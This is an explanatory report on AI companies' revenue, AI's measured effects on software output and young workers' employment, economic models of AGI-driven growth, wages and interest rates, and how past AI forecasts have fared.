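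## How far has capability turned into revenue, output and job losses?

AI companies' sales have grown almost as dramatically as their models have improved, but the effects on output and jobs have been smaller. Programmers who use AI write far more code and release somewhat more software, but there is no sign yet that people use more software as a result. The only workers clearly doing worse are people in their early twenties in jobs that AI can partly do, and economists can't yet tell how much of this AI has caused.

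### Revenue

Most of the sales figures in the news are run rates, which scale up recent revenue to a full year. A fast-growing company's run rate is far above its revenue over the past year. Anthropic's run rate was $65 billion at the end of July 2026, according to Hindustan Times (2026), but the company booked about $35 billion in revenue in the twelve months to September.

| | Run rate | Booked revenue |
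|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $6 billion in 2024, $20 billion at the start of 2026, about $50 billion in September and November 2026 | $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic | $47 billion in May 2026, $65 billion in July | $4.6 billion in 2025, then $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17 billion in the first three quarters of 2026 |

Anthropic's booked revenue is the most reliable of these figures because the company had to disclose it to sell shares. Revenue in 2025 was about twelve times that of 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), and revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times that of a year earlier. Revenue more than doubled from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but growth slowed to 47% in the third. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives third-quarter revenue as $16.96 billion.

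OpenAI counts its revenue differently from Anthropic. Anthropic includes everything customers pay for its models through cloud companies such as Amazon, then gives those companies about 16% of it, whereas OpenAI leaves such sales out. OpenAI told some investors that its September run rate was approaching $70 billion, mainly because it was trying to give a figure comparable with Anthropic's. By its usual method, the figure was just under $50 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026). Raising OpenAI's second-quarter revenue by the same proportion gives $9.4 billion, so Anthropic was probably ahead by either method.

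OpenAI's run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter. Sales had surged after GPT-6 came out in September, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) attributes much of the stall to a disappointing new model, GPT-6.2. Existing AI customers seem to react to a better or worse model within weeks, so slow adoption can't be the only limit on revenue from them.

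Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September, which means that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. This suggests that many found the tools worth having and weren't just experimenting with them. Anthropic also told investors that it earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on computing power, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's revenue rises 45% to $16.8 billion in Q3 ahead of IPO*.

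Some of the demand is less reassuring. Between 5% and 7% of Anthropic's revenue came from distillation, in which other developers train models on Claude's outputs, and two large customers, Meta and Microsoft, have been using in-house tools more. Revenue is also still small compared with the market the companies are aiming at. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached about $100 billion in annualised revenue by July, according to Todd, which is 0.25% of the $40 trillion at which Anthropic values the world's knowledge work.

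### Who uses it, and for how much

About 18% of American firms told the Census Bureau in November 2025 that they used AI, and about 22% did in July 2026, in answer to the same question. If the share kept rising at that pace, half of firms would use AI by early 2031. The figure is a poor guide to how much work AI does, because the survey counts a two-person plumbing business and a bank as one firm each. It also counts a firm as a user whether one employee drafts emails with AI or the whole company has reorganised around it.

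Large companies are further along in deploying AI. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents reporting any effect on earnings was flat at 37%.

Agents may be useful even though the figure is flat. Firms may still be paying the costs of reorganising, which is the dip in the productivity J-curve. Competition can also pass the savings on to customers. If every insurer uses AI to process claims more cheaply, premiums may fall until no insurer earns more than before. Still, if agents were saving large firms a lot of money, at least the early adopters would probably have noticed, and a year of wider use should have changed the figure a little.

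A better measure of use is the share of work that AI helps with. Todd puts this at 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. If AI cut the time those tasks take by a third, it would save 1.9% of all working time. That is about 0.6% a year over the three years since ChatGPT came out, or less if people spend some of the saved time on things of little value. Productivity statistics move by more than that for ordinary reasons, so it isn't surprising that Todd, writing in late October, still saw no large effect on GDP or employment.

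AI adoption is further along in software than in other fields, so software is the best place to see what happens after people start using the tools. According to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, programmers in the United States were using AI to help write about a third of new functions (small units of code) by the end of 2024.

### From writing code to shipping it

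In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its developers a target of doubling their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests (sets of code changes that developers submit and the company checks and accepts). The company paid for AI tools without limits and encouraged people to experiment, so conditions were close to ideal.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, so the company hit its target, but only in the tenth month.

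Some of that increase would have happened anyway, or came from changes that affected everyone. To isolate AI's contribution, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output 46% by April 2026. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who haven't adopted yet, gave average increases of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. That is plausible, but the estimates still leave a wide range for the true effect.

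The developers don't appear to have gamed the target. The median pull request nearly doubled in length, so they weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes also increased faster than routine maintenance. Working more days explains at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure the value of the extra code.

Adopting AI tools raised output by 44% in software projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Banks, insurers and governments run largely on old code, so their gains may be closer to 12%.

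The extra code also doubled the load on each reviewer, because total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received automated review rose from 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also commented less and more often simply approved. The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise, which is encouraging, but this measure would miss security holes and code that becomes hard to maintain.

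The company's spending shows that Anthropic's revenue from a customer can grow much faster than the customer's output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. The cost of AI per pull request therefore rose about twelvefold. The spending may still be a bargain, because for a developer who costs $15,000 a month, $856 adds 6% to the bill in return for perhaps 46% more pull requests.

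A pull request is still some distance from a product that anyone uses. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced the gains further, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, partly so that the comparison group wouldn't include people who were secretly using AI too. These are the effects of agents that work alongside a developer, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

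| Stage | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 741% |
| Files changed | 187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 109% |
| Pull requests | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 26% |
| Releases (versions made available to users) | 20% |

With the effects of autocomplete and unattended agents added, commits rise by 180% and releases by 30%. These figures may be exaggerated, because developers may start using a tool when they are about to get busy anyway. To check for this, the researchers looked at two tools without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits, and the other raised them by 23%, far less than the agents did.

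Much of the first drop may only reflect the fact that AI writes wordier code. The later drops are harder to dismiss, and they fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI mostly speeds up the middle of the job, so the extra code has to wait for the people who plan, test and release the product.

Demirer and colleagues estimate this effect with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. The elasticity of substitution between the two is about 0.25, so extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. With the values that best fit the autocomplete data, even an unlimited supply of free code would raise releases by only about 9%. The model is highly simplified, but by its standard the 20% gain from agents is fairly large, which implies that agents also help with some of the later stages.

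The last loss comes after software is released. A study of four marketplaces found that since mid-2025, developers have put many more new apps on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and somewhat more on Google Play. But total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen on any of these, or on SourceForge, the fourth marketplace. A growing share of new apps get almost no users. The data aren't enough to tell whether the extra apps are bad or people have limited time to discover new ones. The study also doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, which can be valuable without any downloads.

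*So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) also found little change, using a simpler check of how often new versions of the 1,500 most downloaded Python programming packages were released. This sample excludes the abandoned experiments that fill public code sites. The median package had five or six releases each year from 2018 to 2025. However, mature packages may not need more frequent releases, and the data end before most of the 2026 improvement in AI agents.

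### Young workers

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from the payroll company ADP, whose records cover millions of American workers. Studies of this kind combine employment records with ratings of each occupation's exposure to AI, as Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* explains. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, found no economy-wide loss of jobs up to June 2026. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

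The 19% compares young people's employment in the exposed occupations with their employment in the less exposed ones. After November 2022, employment fell about 11% in the first group and grew about 10% in the second, and 0.89 ÷ 1.10 is 0.81. Roughly half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so the figure doesn't mean that a fifth of these young people lost their jobs. Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had, and base pay has hardly changed.

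Several details are consistent with AI being the cause. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to assist their own work. Young workers also did worst in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which language models have a lot of. Experienced workers' employment grew in jobs that rely on knowledge gained through practice. In the Utrecht study, less experienced programmers used AI the most, but the productivity gains went to the experienced ones, which may give employers a reason to prefer experienced staff, at least in software. The software company's records don't clearly support this, since its junior and senior developers gained about equally.

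Remote work could explain some of the same pattern. Exposed jobs are mostly desk jobs, many of which people can do from home. New graduates learn a lot by sitting near experienced colleagues, so a manager with a scattered team may prefer to hire someone who already knows the work. Hiring of young people in exposed occupations would then fall even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained after they controlled for exposure to remote work, and also after they removed technology firms and controlled for rising interest rates. Remote work is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but a control based on occupations can't capture changes in each employer's attitude to training.

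Other weaknesses are more serious. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, so part of it may reflect a worse market for graduates in general. Part of the gap also opened before generative AI was widely used. The gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, and estimates that adjust for changes in each firm's overall hiring depend heavily on how the researchers set up the analysis. A policy brief from SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, cites similar findings from other researchers in the United States and Britain, so the gap is less likely to be a quirk of ADP's data. But those effects begin in 2022, and ChatGPT only came out that November, so few firms could have cut hiring because of it that year.

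Greater output per worker hasn't meant fewer workers at the companies that use AI most. At the software company, total pull requests grew faster than pull requests per developer, which implies that about 50% more people were submitting code, including some managers who had rarely done so before. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, and Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170% over the year. Both firms were expanding quickly, so the same may not hold at a firm whose sales were flat.

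### Slow adoption or weaker tools?

AI has changed the economy less than its test scores would suggest, which could be because adoption is slow or because the tools are weaker than the scores imply. If slow adoption is the cause, large effects will come even if models stop improving, whereas weak tools would delay those effects until the tools improve.

Slow adoption is almost enough to explain why AI hasn't transformed the output of the economy as a whole. A technology that helped with about 6% of tasks couldn't have done so, however good it was. But adoption may be slow because the tools are weak, since firms have little reason to adopt tools that don't do what they need.

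The evidence from software is mixed on whether model quality or slow adoption limits gains more. Among developers who took up Claude Code within three weeks of its release, Demirer and colleagues found that gains held steady for months, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. Gains from autocomplete, whose underlying model didn't change during the study, didn't grow. Both results suggest that model quality limited developers more than lack of practice did. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, by contrast, the gain rose from 1.51-fold after three months of use to 1.99-fold after nine, as slow adoption would predict. But new models came out during those months, and the study couldn't separate the two effects.

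The shift to automated review is evidence that slow adoption is part of the explanation. The company had people check a much smaller share of its code, and its crude measures of quality didn't get worse, so some of the human checking may have been an unnecessary habit. But the poor results on old code suggest that the tools are also weaker than benchmarks indicate, since old code is full of undocumented complications that benchmarks leave out.

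On balance, the models' own limits seem to explain more of what happens while someone is writing code, and slow adoption explains more of what happens outside software. The large loss between code and release could be either. These kinds of data would help to settle it:

| What to measure | If slow adoption is the main cause | If weaker tools are the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Output of people who use one unchanged model for a year | Keeps growing | Soon levels off |
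| Output of experienced users on the day they get a better model | Changes little at first | Jumps |
| New firms built around AI, compared with older rivals | Release far more per employee | Have much the same bottlenecks |
| Earnings at firms that scaled up agents two years ago | Well ahead of recent adopters' | Similar to recent adopters' |

AI companies could fairly easily provide the evidence on individual users by giving randomly chosen customers a new model a few months before the rest. The companies already have usage logs, but customers would need to share what they shipped and how it sold. Without random assignment, the people who get the best model first will tend to be the most eager and skilled, so the comparison will overstate the model's effect.

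The available jobs data don't link payrolls to each employer's actual use of AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a dashboard that tracks monthly employment by age and exposure to AI. It will show quickly if the gap for young workers widens or spreads to older ones. But it measures exposure by occupation, not by employer, so it doesn't distinguish a firm that has never bought an AI tool from one that relies on AI agents. The case that AI reduced hiring of young people would be much stronger if the fall were mainly at firms that use AI heavily. If hiring fell just as much at other firms, remote work or a weak graduate market would be the more likely cause.

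## What each date would mean for growth, wages and interest rates

Even if we knew exactly when AGI would arrive, we would need an economic model to predict how much richer it would make people and what would happen to their wages. Published models' estimates of the extra growth range from less than 0.1 to more than 20 percentage points a year.

### Acemoglu's estimate without AGI

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI would add to American productivity over ten years if it only helped with tasks that already seemed within its reach. His paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, multiplies four numbers. AI could affect 19.9% of work tasks, and firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those, or about 4.6% of all tasks. Early studies of call centres and office writing suggested that AI cut labour costs on such tasks by 27%. Labour makes up 57% of the cost, so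 the total saving per task is about 15%. Saving 15% on 4.6% of tasks raises productivity by 0.7% over the decade.

Acemoglu thought the true gain could be even smaller. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), he reasoned that the early studies mostly covered tasks that are easy for AI, and that firms will find AI harder to use on complex work.

The 4.6% is the most outdated figure. On Todd's estimate, AI was already helping with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, although helping with a task is a looser standard than doing it profitably. The 23% came from research on computer vision, where a firm often has to pay for a separate system for each task. One language model can do thousands of tasks, so the profitable share is probably higher than 23%.

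The 27% may also be too low for newer models. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) replaces it with 175%, a projection from experiments on consultants, data analysts and managers. It also leaves out the 23%, in effect assuming that firms use AI wherever they can, and arrives at a gain of about 20% over ten years. But the 175% is an increase in productivity, which lowers the cost per unit of output by 64% because each worker produces 2.75 times as much. Putting 64% into Acemoglu's calculation gives a gain of 1.7%, or about 7% if firms use AI for every task it could affect.

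All these versions add up savings on existing tasks. They exclude new products and faster research, which is a reasonable simplification for the AI of 2024 but leaves out most of what people expect from AGI.

### Why wages could rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model an economy in which machines eventually do everything. They divide work into small tasks that differ in how much computation a machine needs to do them. As computing power grows, machines can take on harder tasks. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions:

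| Scenario | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Grows about 2% a year | Rise roughly in line with output |
| AGI in 20 years | Eventually grows 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before AGI |
| AGI in 5 years | Reaches 18% growth sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst of automation, with some tasks left that machines can't do | Surges, then grows more slowly | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

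Wages depend on a race between automation and investment. When machines take over a task, the people who used to do it have to compete for the tasks that are left, which pushes wages down. Building more machines pushes wages up, because the machines' output is of little use until people have done the remaining tasks. Korinek and Suh's equations and parameter values give these wages, with the starting wage set at 100:

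| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with the starting stock of capital | Wage with three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 61% (the starting point) | 100 | 168 |
| 70% | 83 | 204 |
| 80% | 44 | 191 |
| 90% | 36 | 76 |
| 100% | 36 | 36 |

If capital is plentiful, wages are double their starting level when machines can do 70% of tasks. Once machines can do every task, an extra worker adds only as much as an extra machine, so the wage falls to 36 however many machines there are. An early date for AGI is bad for wages in this model partly because it leaves less time to build up capital first.

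The 18% growth rate depends almost entirely on the assumption that each unit of capital produces half its own value every year. If it produced 30% instead, growth would be 8%. Korinek and Suh also consider an economy limited by a fixed supply of something, such as land or minerals. Growth then eventually stops, and wages still collapse.

### Epoch's GATE model

Korinek and Suh assume a date for AGI, whereas Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) calculates the pace of automation from how much the world invests. Investment pays for chips and research, which let AI do more tasks. That raises output, part of which goes into more chips and research. Growth can become very fast because AI running on chips does work that once needed people, and a country might double its stock of chips in two years, though it can't double its workforce that quickly.

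In the model's standard run, growth exceeds 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth of 30% requires AI to do 50% to 70% of them. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) adds three obstacles: uncertain investors, companies that can't capture the full benefit of their research, and displaced workers who never find other work. With these included, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks.

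These figures are not forecasts. The standard run gives 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. It also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about sixty times the capital spending of the four largest technology companies that year. Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world is investing too little, but they can't fully explain it. Another possibility is that investors know about obstacles the model leaves out.

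GATE leaves out physical obstacles to growth, because it assumes that AI with enough computing power can replace people at any task without needing robots. But it also leaves out AI's effect on other technologies, which would make growth faster.

### The tasks that machines can't do

The Stanford economist Charles Jones emphasises what happens to the tasks that are hardest to automate. His argument belongs to a family of "weak link" models, which *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) traces to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model. That model is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle would have been lost even if every other part had been perfect. In a less extreme case, a drug company that can design a thousand medicines a day is still limited by how many it can test on patients.

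Weak links also explain why an industry can keep getting more productive but stop contributing much to growth. The average American farm worker produces many times as much as in 1900, but food is now so cheap that farming makes up only about 1% of the economy. Doubling farm productivity again would hardly affect total output. The same could happen to software if AI makes it almost free.

GATE includes this effect too. With its standard setting for how much tasks depend on each other, unlimited AI labour on some tasks would multiply the combined output of AI and human labour by these amounts:

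| Share of tasks with unlimited AI labour | Displaced workers stop working | Displaced workers move to the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 times | 2.5 times |
| 50% | 2.9 times | 5.8 times |
| 90% | 35 times | 345 times |

Total output would rise by less, because it also depends on buildings, equipment and land. The table shows why Jones and Epoch expect such different growth despite using similar economics. A 5.8-fold gain over ten years is 19% a year, while the same gain over forty years is 4.5%. So they disagree mostly about how quickly AI will learn to do the difficult tasks. The last few tasks matter a great deal, because going from half of tasks to 90% adds far more than the first half did.

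According to *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Jones and Christopher Tonetti extend the argument to research. Even when AI can produce new ideas, the parts of research that depend on slowly improving human labour hold the rest back. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed such bottlenecks and eight other counterarguments to explosive growth. They concluded that growth could plausibly become about ten times as fast, but that nobody should be highly confident it will.

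### What economists expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) collects forecasts of the American economy that 69 economists made between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists first used their own beliefs about AI, then assumed a particular pace of AI progress until 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every software engineer and manages companies as well as a highly competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all household and factory tasks faster than people.

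The median forecasts for 2050 below include figures from Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* and InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. Participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in 2025.

| AI progress by 2030 | Average chance | Annual growth | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39% | 2.0% | 59.2% |
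| Moderate | 47% | 2.8% | 57.0% |
| Rapid | 14% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
| Own beliefs, no scenario assumed | | 2.5% | 58% |

In the rapid-progress scenario, the economists attributed only about half of the fall in labor force participation to AI. The AI experts in the survey expected faster growth in that scenario than the economists did, at 5.3% in 2050.

Even 5.3% is far below the 18% in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, though the rapid scenario comes close to describing AGI with robots. The economists expected less growth because firms adopt technology slowly, power plants and data centres take years to build, and the population is ageing. Some also pointed out that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. That is a good reason for caution, but it is weaker evidence about an economy with machines that could do nearly all the work, because no such economy has existed. The economists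 were also unsure of their forecasts, with an 80% range of 1% to 7% for growth in 2050 under rapid progress.

Because of this disagreement, the date of AGI may matter less than what people think will follow it. Suppose growth is 2% a year until AGI arrives and then jumps to a new rate. This is how large the economy would be in 2050, compared with 2026:

| Growth after AGI | AGI in 2032 | AGI in 2047 |
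|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 2.1 times | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 6.3 times | 2.0 times |
| 18% | 22 times | 2.5 times |

Without AGI, the economy in 2050 would be 1.6 times as large as it is today. Someone who expects AGI in 2032 and 3.5% annual growth afterwards expects an economy of about the same size in 2050 as someone who expects AGI in 2047 and 10% growth afterwards.

### Who would get the gains

A larger economy doesn't make everyone richer. Suppose AI can do a job for $10 that a firm used to pay a worker $100 to do. Who gets the $90 depends on competition:

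| | Who gains most of the $90 |
|---|---|
| One AI company has no close rivals | The AI company, which can charge nearly $100 |
| Several AI companies compete, but the firm has no rivals | The firm, which pays about $10 and keeps its prices up |
| AI companies compete, and so do the firms that use AI | Customers, because prices fall |

In each case the worker loses $100 in wages. If he finds other work that pays $60, he is $40 worse off and everyone else is $90 better off, so the total gain is $50. If he never works again, the economy produces no more than before and uses $10 of computing to do it. Most estimates of AI's total value therefore depend on displaced workers finding other useful work.

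AI owners might not keep a large share of the gains for long. Korinek and Suh expect computing power to earn very high returns at first, and ordinary ones once companies have built enough of it. The gains could then pass to customers, or to the owners of land and minerals if those are scarce. Workers could also do well if society reserves some jobs for people, as it might for judges and priests. With enough such jobs, wages in the model keep growing even when machines could do everything.

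The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected the gains to be concentrated. Under rapid progress, their median forecast was that the richest 10% of Americans would own 75% of the country's wealth in 2030 and 80% in 2050. The share was last that high in 1939. The model in the *GATE* technical paper can't show how the gains would be shared, because a single imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions and the model produces no wages, prices or interest rates.

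### Why AGI should raise interest rates

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that long-term interest rates should already be high if investors expect AGI to make people much richer. A person who expects to be rich in ten years has little reason to save now and would rather borrow. When most people want to borrow, they have to offer lenders a higher rate.

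Economists relate the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), *r*, to expected growth in consumption, *g*, with the equation *r* = *ρ* + *γg*. Here *ρ* is how impatient people are, and *γ* is how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. If *ρ* is 1% and *γ* is 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%.

Fear of extinction raises rates too, since there is no point in saving for a future nobody will live to see, so both optimists and pessimists about AGI should expect high rates. When Chow and colleagues first made the argument in 2023, real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either AGI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating its likelihood.

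However, a substantial chance of AGI might barely show in long-term rates. The next table uses the same values of *ρ* and *γ*, and a boom means that growth rises from 2% to 10% and stays there:

| What lenders expect | 10-year real rate | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| No boom | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% chance of a boom starting in 3 years | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| 50% chance of a boom starting in 3 years | 5.4% | 4.9% |
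| A certain boom starting in 23 years | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| A certain boom starting in 3 years | 8.6% | 10.2% |

A 50% chance of a boom raises the 30-year rate by much less than half as much as a certain boom would. Savings are worth most to people if the boom never comes, so lenders give that possibility extra weight. A 10% chance raises the rate by only 0.3 percentage points, which would be easy to miss among the effects of inflation and government borrowing. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors aren't confident of an early boom, but investors may still think one is possible.

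The effect on interest rates also depends on the type of growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI mainly gives people more of what they already buy, an extra dollar will be worth less to them later. But if it leads to a treatment that adds twenty healthy years to their lives, they may want to save for it, which would push rates down.

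### How bonds react to new models

Another test of the argument is how interest rates change when investors learn something about AI. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at yields on American government bonds around the releases of major models. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at the current price. In the paper's July 2026 version, which covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025, long-term yields fell. At some maturities the average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points, and it lasted about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds also fell, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

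Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters moved their date for general AI earlier (17 releases) or later (13 releases) around that time. Yields fell clearly only around the releases where the date moved earlier. The simple theory predicts the opposite, because good news about AI should raise yields.

The result is suggestive but not conclusive. If release dates had nothing to do with yields, a fall this unusual across all 30 releases would occur about 4% of the time when measured over 15 trading days on either side of each release, and about 13% of the time with 30 trading days on either side. A second test, with weaker assumptions about how companies time their releases, gives 8% and 15%. The evidence is stronger for the 17 good-news releases alone.

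In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren found that yields rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download and run. When he combined open and closed models, the average effect was close to zero. This could mean that investors expect the two kinds of model to benefit different people, or that the original result depends too much on which releases the researchers count.

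Taken literally, the simplest model implies that each release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or about 1.5 points across all 30 releases. That would eliminate most of normal growth. Andrews and Farboodi doubt the model's assumptions, and other economists have proposed explanations for how yields could fall even when investors are optimistic about AI.

AGI's effect on interest rates may depend on who gets the gains. In Caleb Maresca's model, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. AI makes shareholders richer, but people who depend on wages expect to be poorer, so they want safe savings. Maresca's earlier model, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), has the opposite result. Control of future AI labour goes to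 those who are already wealthy, so people compete to own capital and demand 10% to 16% a year to lend their money instead. Given these different results, nobody can infer much about AGI from an interest rate without first knowing who will benefit.

*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) suggests that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this, because the price of insurance against a US government default didn't change much around the releases.

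Fear of a disaster that people survive could also lower yields. Suppose the next year has a 90% chance of 10% growth and a 10% chance of disaster. With the same *ρ* and *γ* as before, the real interest rate would be about 22% if the disaster killed everyone. If it halved everyone's income but the government still repaid its debts, the rate would be slightly below zero, because a safe bond is most valuable to people who have just become poor. Andrews and Farboodi's simplified model suggests that greater uncertainty explains little of the fall in yields, but it assumes a smooth range of outcomes, so it isn't a good test of the effect of rare disasters.

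It is also hard to profit from knowing that rates are too low. A trader who expects a boom can bet against long-term bonds, but she loses money if a recession lowers rates first, and her lenders may close the bet before AGI arrives. If she expects extinction and is right, she won't be alive to collect. So a few well-informed traders might not be able to move a market as large as the one for American government debt.

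This is less of a problem for the earliest forecasts, since someone confident that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will arrive in 2027 wouldn't have to wait long. But a SAR would raise interest rates only if lenders expected it to make people richer soon. If AGI arrives in 2029 and firms need twenty years to reorganise before growth accelerates, the ten-year rate in the table is 3%, the same as if nobody expected AGI.

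## Whose forecasts have held up so far?

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI in 2030 or 2050, but the deadlines have passed for some older forecasts and for many shorter-range forecasts about AI.

The early record is poor. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that machines would match people at any work within twenty years, and by 1985 they had not. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to 1950. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years away. Experts' dates resembled non-experts', and recent predictions resembled those that had already failed. Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* reports that the 2012 study found experts no more accurate than the public, which slightly overstates the finding because many of the predicted dates were still in the future in 2012.

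Researchers did better on narrower questions. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* revisited the 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey and, on a first look at the totals, judged the forecasts "just right". AI had reached some milestones, such as writing school essays, but not others, such as folding laundry.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, sits on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel. In October 2026 he compared the previous 18 months of AI progress with what people had expected. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, and that AI experts had underestimated it by less. Company leaders had been somewhat too optimistic, and he suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months.

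| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
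| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

These misses look more similar in percentage terms than in time. Revenue reached the level expected for December about five months early, and the time horizon did so about eight months early. FrontierMath scores got close to Todd's forecast for 2030 more than three years early.

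Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between that trend and the older one. He also didn't appreciate that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Suppose a model's odds of solving a problem double every few months. A score of 2% becomes 4% after one doubling and about 40% after five. Someone who expected a gain of two percentage points in each of those five periods would forecast 12%.

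Todd chose the questions and graded his own answers. He had also argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so a finding that almost everyone underestimated the pace of progress suits his case. But he also reports a forecast that may have been too high, which put the leading AI companies' revenue at $225 billion by the end of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were at roughly $120 billion combined in the autumn.

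The Forecasting Research Institute has reached a similar view of its own panel, writing in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. It had seen the same thing in its 2022 tournament, where superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened on four questions about AI benchmarks, and AI experts gave 24.6%. One question was whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters put the chance at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold standard that year with 35 points out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

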